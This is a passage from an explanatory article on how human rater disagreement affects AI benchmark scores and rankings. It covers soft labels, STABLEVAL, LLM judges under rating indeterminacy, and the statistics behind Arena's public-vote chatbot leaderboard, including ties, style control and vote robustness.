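3. It combines the general pattern with the votes on each post. If $Y_i$ lists the number of votes for each verdict on post $i$, the plausible shares for that post follow the distribution $\text{Dirichlet}(\hat{\alpha} + Y_i)$.
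4. It draws one set of shares for every post from these distributions and takes the verdict with the largest share as the oracle's answer.
5. It scores the oracle's answers against the published labels, repeats the draw thousands of times and averages the scores.

The third step prevents a few votes from being treated as certainty. The post about the salesperson got seven votes, all NTA. If the fitted parameters were 3 for NTA, 1.5 for YTA and 0.5 for each of the other three verdicts, the best estimate of the share of users who would vote NTA would be (7 + 3)/(7 + 6), or 77%, rather than 100%.

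In 2020, Lourie and colleagues reported the results as macro F1. The second column gives results for the companion dataset, in which crowd workers chose the less ethical of two actions.

| | Forum posts | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ceiling (BEST) | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| Human performance | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Best model tested | 0.305 | 0.783 |

The models are long out of date, but the ceiling and the human score don't depend on them. On forum posts, the ceiling is far above the human score because the oracle uses the combined opinion of an unlimited number of people, whereas one person mostly relies on their own. Lourie and colleagues consider human performance a misleadingly low target for ambiguous tasks. A model that scored 0.60 on the forum posts would be called "superhuman" because it beat the human score, but it would still be well below the ceiling.

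BEST only estimates the ceiling. In simulations, its estimates were within 1% of the true macro F1 when the data resembled the forum's, and within about 3% when each item had only three votes. But it assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on a post is unrelated to the verdict. Neither assumption seems to hold on the forum, because people can read earlier comments before they vote, and posts with a YTA verdict draw more comments than posts with an NTA verdict. If early votes influence later ones, the same post could get a different majority in a second thread. BEST uses only one thread per post, so it would then probably set the ceiling too high.

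Another reason not to treat 0.707 as a hard limit is that the oracle always gives the most likely verdict, which is the best strategy for accuracy but not necessarily for macro F1. Macro F1 gives a rare verdict such as INFO the same weight as NTA, so a predictor might score higher by guessing rare verdicts more often.

Knowing the ceiling changes how good a model looks, but dividing every model's score by 0.707 would leave their order the same.

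### Predicting the split instead of the winner

Expected agreement uses the votes but still scores a single answer from the model, so the best strategy is always to pick the majority's answer. Some benchmarks instead compare the probability a model assigns to each answer with the share of raters who chose it. The published label is then a soft label, and a model loses points for putting nearly all its probability on one answer when raters disagree.

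Comparing a model's probabilities with the raters' shares can change the order even more. Suppose a Model C answers all five unanimous items correctly and gives the majority's answer a probability of 45% on each contested item, where 60% of raters chose it. If it must choose, it picks the minority's answer on every contested item, so its majority accuracy is 50%. Model C has the lowest accuracy of the three models but by far the smallest error. The average squared difference between its probabilities and the raters' shares is 0.011, compared with 0.12 for Model B and 0.18 for Model A if those two are certain of every answer.

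Lourie and colleagues found a mild case of this when they trained the language model BERT in four ways on the forum posts. They scored each version by macro F1 and by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the verdicts people gave. The version trained on soft labels had the lowest macro F1 of the four (0.212, against 0.235 for the highest) but the best cross-entropy (1.053, against 1.081 for the version trained on majority labels). The differences in F1 are small enough that chance could explain them.

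The change was much larger in EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with six raters per tweet. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that the team ranked first against the majority labels came only 14th to 16th against the distribution of labels. A team that works mainly on choosing the right label has little reason to make its system's probabilities match the share of raters who chose each label, and might do much better if it tried. The lower rank therefore does not necessarily mean that the system was less able to predict disagreement than its rivals were. Still, anyone using the rankings to choose a system would have reached very different conclusions from the two tables.

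### STABLEVAL and the weighting of raters

Another option is to change how much each rater counts. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, estimate every rater's typical errors in much the same way as Dawid and Skene, but don't convert the result into one label per item. They keep the estimated probability of each quality level and give the system partial credit:

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_{c} \gamma_{ic}\, v(c)$$

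Here $\gamma_{ic}$ is the probability that response $i$ belongs to level $c$, and $v(c)$ is the value of that level, such as 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. A response with probabilities of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55 for those levels would receive a credit of 0.725, while a rule that picked the most likely level would give it 1. A system's score is its average credit. To show how uncertain the score is, the method recalculates it on 1,000 random resamples of the items.

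Bonagiri and colleagues compared this score with majority voting on four datasets.

| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Responses | Unanimous | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 960 | 16.6% | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations with chatbots) | 2 | 8 | 2,894 | 78.4% | 0 |
| QAGS (whether summaries are factual) | 2 | 169 | 953 | 65.6% | 0 |
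| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 39 | 69.2% | 5 |

Scores changed in all four datasets. In MT-Bench, the score of the chatbot Vicuna rose from 0.478 to 0.622 and Alpaca's from 0.150 to 0.290, but the order of the six chatbots stayed the same. Most chatbots' scores were too far from those ranked next to them for the adjustment to change the order. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were only a point apart, but both gained about six points.

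ConvAbuse is a weak test of whether the rule matters, because its raters mostly agreed and it contains only two systems, whose scores were far apart (0.154 and 0.029 under majority voting). Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and STABLEVAL all ranked them in the same order, as nearly any rule would. QAGS also has only two entries, each a summarisation system paired with its own set of news articles. The gap between them shrank from 26 points to 19, but their order stayed the same.

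The many changes in MSLR are also weak evidence that the rule matters. MSLR has only two raters, who disagreed on 12 of the 39 responses. Those cases have no majority, so even "majority voting" needs a tie-break. Each system has between four and eight responses. One system moved from second place to first because its score on five responses rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Further down, another pair swapped places and a tie for last place was broken. With so little data, a few more responses could easily have changed the order again.

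#### Stability

Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL mainly to produce rankings that stay the same when the benchmark uses only some of its raters. In MT-Bench, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank across random subsets of raters averaged 0.20 places with STABLEVAL and 0.26 with majority voting. In MSLR, STABLEVAL's rankings were less stable than majority voting's, at 0.59 places compared with 0.50.

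They also argue that majority voting is never perfectly stable if even one item is decided by a single vote. But changing one label doesn't necessarily change a ranking, and their own results include an apparent counterexample. In QAGS, each summary sentence has three yes/no ratings, and about a third of the sentences have split ratings, so a single vote decided their labels. Yet majority voting produced the same ranking in every test. The proof sketch adds the condition that the systems' scores must be close, and the argument seems to depend mostly on this condition.

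Simulations support that reading. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, majority voting still ranked the systems with 98.8% accuracy, and STABLEVAL with 99.8%. Accuracy fell further, to 96.9% and 97.6%, in the condition that the paper describes as having small differences in quality between systems. (One caption lists the more widely spaced qualities under that name, apparently by mistake.)

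Stability helps make results reproducible, but it doesn't show that a ranking is right. Ranking chatbots alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable but wouldn't measure their quality. Like Dawid–Skene, STABLEVAL can also mistake raters who consistently disagree with the majority for unreliable ones.

#### What counts as a tie

Bonagiri and colleagues found one change in the ranking order on MT-Bench, and it came from their earlier decision about how to convert human comparisons into grades. The raters had compared two answers at a time and chosen a winner or declared a tie. STABLEVAL requires a grade for each answer, so the researchers counted a win as "correct", a loss as "incorrect" and a tie as "partly correct". They then tried five other conversions.

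| Treatment of ties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| Left out | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Counted as losses | 0.754 | 0.724 |
| Counted as wins | 0.930 | 0.939 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo took first place when ties counted as wins. Its score also depended more on how ties were counted, which suggests that it tied more often. The top two chatbots were statistically indistinguishable in that case, and the other four kept their places under every conversion. Still, the definition of "correct" changed which chatbot ranked first, in a dataset where replacing majority voting changed nothing. People who build leaderboards from public votes between chatbots also have to decide how to count ties.

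The conversion also labels an answer both "correct" and "incorrect" if it beats a weak rival and loses to a strong one, even when every rater agrees about both comparisons. This probably causes some of the low agreement in MT-Bench. STABLEVAL would then be treating differences between opponents as differences between raters, so its success on MT-Bench is less clear evidence about human disagreement than it seems.

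### When several answers are acceptable

Language models increasingly replace human raters in evaluations. Before relying on such a *judge*, researchers usually check how often its ratings match human ones, and may choose the judge with the highest agreement. The human labels then influence the scores of every system the judge later evaluates.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study the effects of *rating indeterminacy*, which occurs when raters consider more than one answer reasonable. For example, a rater might think that a comment could fairly be called toxic or not toxic, depending on how one reads the question. A *forced-choice* task still requires the rater to pick one answer, while a *response-set* task lets the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable.

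In an invented example, 40% of people think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 35% think "not toxic" is, and 25% would accept either but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Two models each judge the comment many times, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

| | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 65% |
| Judge X | 65% | 65% |
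| Judge Y | 40% | 40% |

Judge X accepts the same answers as people do, but chooses "toxic" when both answers seem reasonable. Judge Y never accepts both. In a forced-choice comparison, Judge Y looks perfect and Judge X looks poor. But if a platform wants to hide comments that at least half of its users could reasonably call toxic, only Judge X makes the right decision.

This can't be inferred from the forced choices, because many different response sets would produce the same 40%. Guerdan and colleagues express the missing information as the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, that probability is 25/60, or about 42%.

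An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the experiments in more detail. They covered 11 rating tasks on qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, and each judge rated every item ten times. The judges resolved indeterminacy very differently. When they rated the fluency of summaries, the probability of also accepting the positive answer ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges.

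The researchers then chose judges by various agreement measures and tested them on two practical tasks: deciding which outputs to suppress and estimating what share of outputs has some property. In the final version, which covers nine commercial models, judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

The ranking didn't always change. On SNLI, a language inference dataset, the judge with the highest kappa also gave the least biased estimates. For summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on a common measure of the distance between two distributions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The measure compares full distributions of answers, so keeping all the votes did not prevent this mistake. For this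 comparison, the researchers assumed that people would have accepted only the answers they chose, so the missing information was about the judges, whose forced choices left out other answers they would have accepted.

The main weakness of these experiments is that nobody had asked the human raters for response sets. Guerdan and colleagues had only the raters' forced choices, so they tried a range of assumptions about which other answers the raters would have accepted, based on what they had measured for the models. The 31% is the worst result they report, and the real loss depends on which other answers people would accept. On average, the loss grew with the assumed probability that people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. One of the forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets until that probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

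The researchers estimate that benchmark builders could recover most of the lost information by collecting both kinds of ratings for 100 items. Builders could also add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Response sets take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover ratings on a continuous scale.

### Separate scores for agreed and disputed items

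A benchmark can also score models separately on items or questions with high and low agreement. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) did this in *Rethinking Ground Truth* for models that process video and text. People had answered five questions about 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to a 2024 state election in Germany. The researchers divided the questions into high and low agreement at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667. Raters agreed well on whether a post was political (0.81) and whether it concerned the state of Saxony (0.74). They agreed less on whether it was meant to entertain (0.55), was intolerant (0.48) or encouraged reflection (0.38).

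For the first two questions, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models' answers with the majority label using F1, where higher is better. For the other three, they used the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the model's share of "yes" answers over five runs and people's share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Entertainment (Brier) | Reflection (Brier) |
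|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7 billion | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72 billion | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to do best where people agree but often do worse than medium-sized ones where people disagree. Their table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The medium-sized Gemma was already slightly ahead of the larger one on the Saxony question and level with it on the political question, so its lead on disputed questions is not a reversal. The larger Qwen did better than the smaller one on two of the three disputed questions. The clearest reversal is on intolerance, where the smaller Qwen came much closer to the human answers than the larger one, despite being far worse at recognising posts about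 Saxony.

The absolute scores are more worrying than the comparison. If the Brier score is the plain squared error the paper describes, a program that gave every post a 50% probability of "yes" would score no worse than 0.25. Every model in the study scored worse than 0.25 on entertainment. The models may have been too consistent, since a model that gives the same answer in all five runs is treated as certain. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident in this way.

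Splitting by question also makes the two groups differ in more than agreement. The disputed questions concern different qualities, and the researchers scored them with a different measure. Splitting the items within one question avoids both problems.

#### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga studied 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not, so every disputed comment has a two-to-one vote. They tested fine-tuned encoders (smaller language models trained on the labelled comments), GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models built for Arabic. The models made a disproportionate share of their errors on the disputed comments.

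However, even a good model should be expected to make more errors on disputed comments. When three raters split two to one, one of them disagrees with the majority label. A model that copied one rater perfectly would get every unanimous comment right but, on average, only two thirds of the disputed ones. A model's accuracy on disputed comments should therefore be compared with about 67%, not with its accuracy on unanimous ones.

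GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders had fairly similar macro F1 scores but tended to make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled too many comments as sexist, including religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. The encoders missed sexism that was implicit, prescribed how women should behave, or was phrased as a compliment. A moderator who chose between them by macro F1 would not know whether to expect wrongly removed comments or missed sexism.

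Different label meanings may explain part of the contrast. The raters had a written definition, which covered demeaning women, discriminating against them, reinforcing stereotypes and justifying harm. When Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition, it still over-flagged, but less. Some of its errors therefore seem to have come from a broader idea of sexism than the raters', and others from applying the shared definition differently.

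Training on soft labels left the encoders' macro F1 largely unchanged, but it moved their predictions closer to the raters' judgements on disputed comments and further away on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each rater enabled the models to identify reliably which comments people would dispute.

### When the order of two models can change

The order of two models depends only on the items they answer differently, because the other items add the same amount to both scores. In the invented benchmark, Models A and B differ on three items, so their order depends on whether the one unanimous item outweighs the two contested ones.

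This limits how much a new aggregation rule can change the gap between two models' accuracies. Suppose the rule changes some of the gold labels but keeps every item, and let $d$ be the share of all items that get a new label and on which the two models disagree. On each of these items, one model can go from right to wrong while the other goes from wrong to right, so the gap can change by at most $2d$, and a lead larger than that cannot be reversed.

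For example, Model A might lead Model B by 40 items on a benchmark of 1,000 yes/no items, or four percentage points. A new rule then changes 50 labels, including 15 on items where the models gave different answers. Each of those 15 changes moves the lead by two items, because one model gains a correct answer and the other loses one. The lead can therefore shrink by at most 30 items, and Model A stays ahead. If the models had differed on 30 of the changed items, the lead could shrink by up to 60. Model B would overtake only if at least 26 of those 30 changes favoured it, because changes favouring Model A would offset some of its gains.

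A new labelling rule changes the scores but not the ranking if one model leads by a wide margin, if the models gain and lose about equally from the new labels, or if, under both rules, one model is right on every item that the other gets right. Large gaps between models probably kept most of the ranking unchanged in MT-Bench. When yes/no items are scored by expected agreement instead of majority labels, the ranking also stays the same if every item has the same majority share, because every mistake then lowers the score by the same amount.

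The ranking of models can change if their scores are close and they make different kinds of mistakes, particularly on items where the vote was close. It is most likely to change if a new labelling rule moves labels in one direction. Counting ties as wins did this in MT-Bench and helped the chatbot that seems to have tied more often. For the Arabic comments, a rule that called a comment sexist if any one of the three raters did would change every two-to-one "not sexist" label to "sexist". Compared with the encoders, this would probably help GPT-5.6 Terra, which flags too many comments as sexist. A rule that required all three raters to agree would probably help the encoders.

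## Public votes between chatbots

Some chatbot rankings use public votes instead of an answer key. A user types a question, reads two answers without knowing which chatbots wrote them, and votes for one. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, and it became Arena in 2026. It is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, with annualised revenue of $100 million from that service, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The company reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. Its ranking for text conversations covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026.

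Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which leaves the meaning of "better" to each voter. Voters can also choose "Tie" or "Both are bad", according to a guide by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong. The chatbots' names appear only after the vote, and a vote doesn't count if the voter already knows them.

An item on Arena is a prompt with two answers, normally rated only by the person who wrote the prompt. That person knows best what they wanted, but with one vote per item, nobody can calculate how often two voters would agree. The video rankings used to be an exception, because other people could vote on the same pair of clips. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote on videos since the site moved video voting off the chat platform Discord.

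### From votes to a ranking

Since no item has a majority, the aggregation rule has to combine votes across items. The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. In 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which made the ratings much more stable, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site. The model gives each chatbot $i$ a single strength, $\theta_i$, and assumes that

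$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The difference between two strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds that one chatbot beats the other. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B (odds of 1.5 to 1), and B wins 75% against C (3 to 1). A's strength exceeds B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and B's exceeds C's by ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the differences multiplies the odds, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This is useful because 427 chatbots make almost 91,000 pairs.

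Arena converts the strengths into scores that resemble chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon. A seven-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Each model also has a *rank spread*, the best and worst places it could hold given the models' margins of error. As LMArena explains, a model's best place is one more than the number of other models whose lowest plausible scores are above its highest. Its worst place is one more than the number whose highest plausible scores are above its lowest. The table shows some places from a slightly earlier version of Arena's ranking.

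| Place | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 9 | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4 to 20 |
| 24 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9 to 50 |

The margins of error reflect chance variation in which votes were collected. More votes would narrow them even if the voters all meant different things by "better".

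### What a win means

A voter might choose an answer because it is correct, pleasant to read, neatly formatted with headings and lists, or longer and looks more thorough. Voters may struggle to judge correctness, since they often ask questions because they don't know the answers. The Bradley–Terry model treats every vote as a measure of the same strength.

Suppose voters who check facts choose chatbot X over Y 70% of the time, while voters who care about tone choose Y 80% of the time. If 60% of the votes come from the fact-checkers, X wins 50% of all votes (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2). The model then rates X and Y as equal, although each group prefers one of them. If the fact-checkers' share rises to 70%, X wins 55% and moves ahead without any change to either chatbot.

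Chatbots can also beat one another in a circle. If a third of voters rank three chatbots A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the model gives all three chatbots the same strength and predicts an even split of votes between any two.

Arena publishes separate rankings by subject, which partly address this problem. About a third of the text votes are on prompts that Arena classes as software and IT. In a ranking based only on those votes, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point instead of seven. This is only weak evidence that a chatbot's relative strength depends on the subject, since the leader was the same and the change in its lead could be due to chance.

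#### Controlling for style

Bradley–Terry can include other influences on the vote. For a feature such as length, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \beta x)}}$$

where $x$ measures how much longer one answer is and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of length on votes. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time with answers that are always twice as long, and votes across the site imply that doubling the length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.8. At equal length, X's odds would fall from 1.5 to 1.5/1.8, so it would win only 45% of the time and rank below Y.

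When the operators first published a style-controlled text ranking in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This suggests that length and formatting had helped the two smaller models. The adjustment can overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by including something useful, and the method does not separate that effect from a preference for length itself. In August 2025, Arena returned its search ranking to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style affected votes differently in search.

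The operators have since corrected for other influences. In March 2026 they began turning 10% of ordinary conversations with one chatbot into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each effect before counting the votes. An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. The preference for the same company is less clearly a bias, since some users may reasonably want the next answer to match the conversation so far, so whether to correct for it depends on what the operators think "better" should mean.

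### What a tie means

A voter may choose "Tie" because both answers seem equally good, because the question was so easy that any chatbot could answer it, or because they have no opinion. A separate "Both are bad" button lets voters distinguish the case where both answers are bad, but the ranking preserves that distinction only if it treats the two buttons differently.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the historical data it examines, the site counted a tie as one win and one loss for each chatbot, and a decisive vote as two wins or two losses. A tie therefore pulls the two ratings together. The chess formula gives a chatbot rated 1,500 an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1,300. A tie is worth only 0.5, so the higher rating falls. This makes sense if the tie shows that the chatbots are closer in ability than their ratings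 imply, but not if they tied because the question was easy, such as naming the capital of France.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties are evidence of equal ability. They used about 106,000 votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on search systems and 30,000 on models that process images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset were ties. For each vote in order, they predicted the result from the current ratings, then updated the ratings. They predicted a tie when the two expected scores were close enough. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after ties, but still counted ties when measuring accuracy.

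Ignoring ties improved the predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (another chess system) and 0.5% for TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match video game players. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. The absolute gain was small. On the search data, for example, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

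Tang and colleagues' other results are stronger evidence about what ties mean. If ties showed equal ability, they should be much more common between chatbots with similar ratings. But they were about equally common whatever the difference in ratings, except in the tenth of contests with the largest differences, where they were 4% to 11% less likely. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If many ties meant that both answers were bad, one might expect more ties on the hardest prompts, but there were not significantly more. However, the analysis treats all ties alike, and users might have rated the difficulty differently from GPT-4.1.

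Tang and colleagues conclude that ties mostly reflect the question, and that rating systems should account for its properties. Ties could still contain some information about the chatbots' ability that the usual formulas use badly. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in allowance for draws, gained least from ignoring them, which fits this explanation.

Arena also publishes a text ranking that leaves out ties. Comparing it with the main ranking suggests that about a quarter of the leading models' votes were ties in November 2026. The first eight places are the same in both. An Anthropic model moves up from 11th to 9th, but the models in 9th to 11th place are within a point of one another in the main ranking. Leaving out ties changes the distances between scores much more than the order. The gap between first and 300th place is 238 points with ties and 337 without them.

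Dropping ties widens the gaps between chatbots' ratings because a tie gives the weaker chatbot half a win. If a strong chatbot wins 60% of its contests with a weak one, ties 25% and loses 15%, it scores 72.5% with ties counted as half a win and 80% with ties dropped. On the chess rating scale, these are leads of 168 and 241 points. The order can also change if some chatbots tie more often than others, as it did for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in MT-Bench when Bonagiri and colleagues counted ties as wins.

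The main ranking now contains two kinds of vote. In ordinary contests, a user who sees no difference can choose a tie. In contests that interrupt a conversation with one chatbot, the user can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skipped contests. A lack of preference can therefore bring two chatbots' ratings closer together in the first kind of contest but has no effect in the second if the user skips. An evaluation tool from NVIDIA separates more of these cases, with buttons for a tie, two bad answers and skipping, and it distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones.

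### How many votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that contributed most, and recalculated the ranking to check that the order had changed.

| Data | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
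|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena (web programming) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places in the Chatbot Arena data. Both of the removed votes were upsets in which one of those versions lost to a chatbot ranked 43rd or 45th. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does, so these votes had an unusually large influence. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

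This is a worst-case test, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly leave the order unchanged. Two nearly identical versions of GPT-4 could also be expected to have nearly identical scores. The basketball result shows that first place can depend on very few results even when everyone agrees what a win is. The test is good evidence against treating a narrow lead as meaningful, but it doesn't show that the difference between 1st and 100th place is unreliable. Publishing margins of error doesn't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was alone in first place even after allowing for the margins, but lost that position when they removed a few votes.

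They suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also had only six chatbots, so wider gaps between them may partly explain the difference.

The November 2026 ranking has far more votes, but new models still enter with only a few thousand. The leader is four points ahead in the version with margins of error, which amounts to about 0.6 percentage points in its win rate. By a rough calculation that weights every vote equally, the lead would disappear if about 25 of the leader's 4,273 votes had been losses instead of wins.

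Dishonest or careless votes are a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. In another, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Like other filters for careless raters, this one could exclude sincere voters with unusual tastes.

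### What the crowd can measure

The operators argue that a fixed test cannot capture how people use chatbots. LMArena points out that users bring their own questions and vote unpaid because they care about the answers, and that some are specialists whom labelling firms could not hire. About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so a developer cannot train a model on the answers in advance. LMArena accepts that people judge differently: "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"

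Much of the case for public votes is convincing. An answer key can show whether a medical fact is right, but not whether the person who asked found the explanation clear. Someone who wants a wedding speech is a better judge of it than a stranger applying a guideline. New prompts also protect against memorisation, one of the main weaknesses of published tests.

Developers can still learn what voters like in general. In April 2025, a special version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in LMArena's ranking. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly released version and changed its rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes wider problems, including undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores, and unequal access to Arena's data, which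 made it easier for some companies to tailor their models to the site.

Private testing can raise a score by luck alone. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of ten points, the highest score will be about eight points too high on average, slightly more than Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately, but Arena marks the published score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. Those votes should correct for luck, but not for the developer tuning the model to voters' tastes.

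Arena's rankings are good evidence of which answers its users prefer on the prompts they submit. They are weaker evidence of which answers are correct, or of what other people would prefer, because the users are volunteers and a third of the votes concern software.

The operators have begun to add other measures. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, they launched a ranking that uses models trained on past votes to evaluate chatbots. These models can evaluate a new chatbot without waiting for users to vote, but nobody recorded the reasons for the votes they were trained on. A ranking of AI agents, launched a month earlier, uses signals from users' work, such as whether they download a file or have to repeat a request.

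These signals need definitions too. One of them, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit and one that made many had more chances to succeed. In September 2026, Arena kept the name but changed the score to cover every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time counted.

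## Publishing disagreement, and the case for a single label

Suppose five raters judge a forum comment, and three call it toxic. Instead of recording only "toxic", the benchmark's makers could publish the split, each rater's answer, the raters' answers to narrower questions, or the label with a description of where it came from.

| What they publish | For this comment | What it needs | Where it fails |
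|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 60% toxic, 40% not toxic | Several raters per item | Slips and different definitions can produce the same split |
| Separate labels for raters or groups | Raters 1, 2 and 3: toxic. Raters 4 and 5: not toxic | Raters who label many items, and codes that link their labels | Results may not apply to new raters, and members of a group can disagree |
| Criterion-level labels | Insulting: 5 of 5. Could incite violence: 0 of 5 | An agreed list of criteria, and more answers per item | A criterion can be as vague as the label |
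| Label with its origin | "Toxic" by majority vote of five crowd workers, who answered "Is this comment toxic?" | Accurate records | Readers still don't know what the workers meant by "toxic" |

In this example, only the criterion-level labels show that the raters agree about the comment and disagree about the word.

Separate labels help when an average would not represent any rater's view. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example in which four raters used a scale from −5 to 5 to judge how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests a weak similarity that none of them reported. A soft label would preserve the spread, but readers could tell whether the same two raters always give high scores only if each rater's labels were linked across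 items.

Labels for groups require less data than labels for individuals, but someone has to choose the groups. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of hate speech in which race helped predict who would disagree, but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem helped a great deal. A benchmark with separate labels for men and women would have missed most of this disagreement.

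The easiest change is to state a label's origin in the question. This can replace "Was the poster at fault?", which may have no agreed answer, with "Did most commenters on this forum blame the poster?", which has one. However, a high score on the second question is only evidence that a model can predict the forum's judgements.

### Scoring a soft label

One way to score a model against soft labels is the average *Manhattan distance*:

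$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\left|p_{ik} - t_{ik}\right|$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$ on item $i$, $t_{ik}$ is the share of raters who chose that answer, and $N$ is the number of items. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the model puts all its probability on answers nobody chose.

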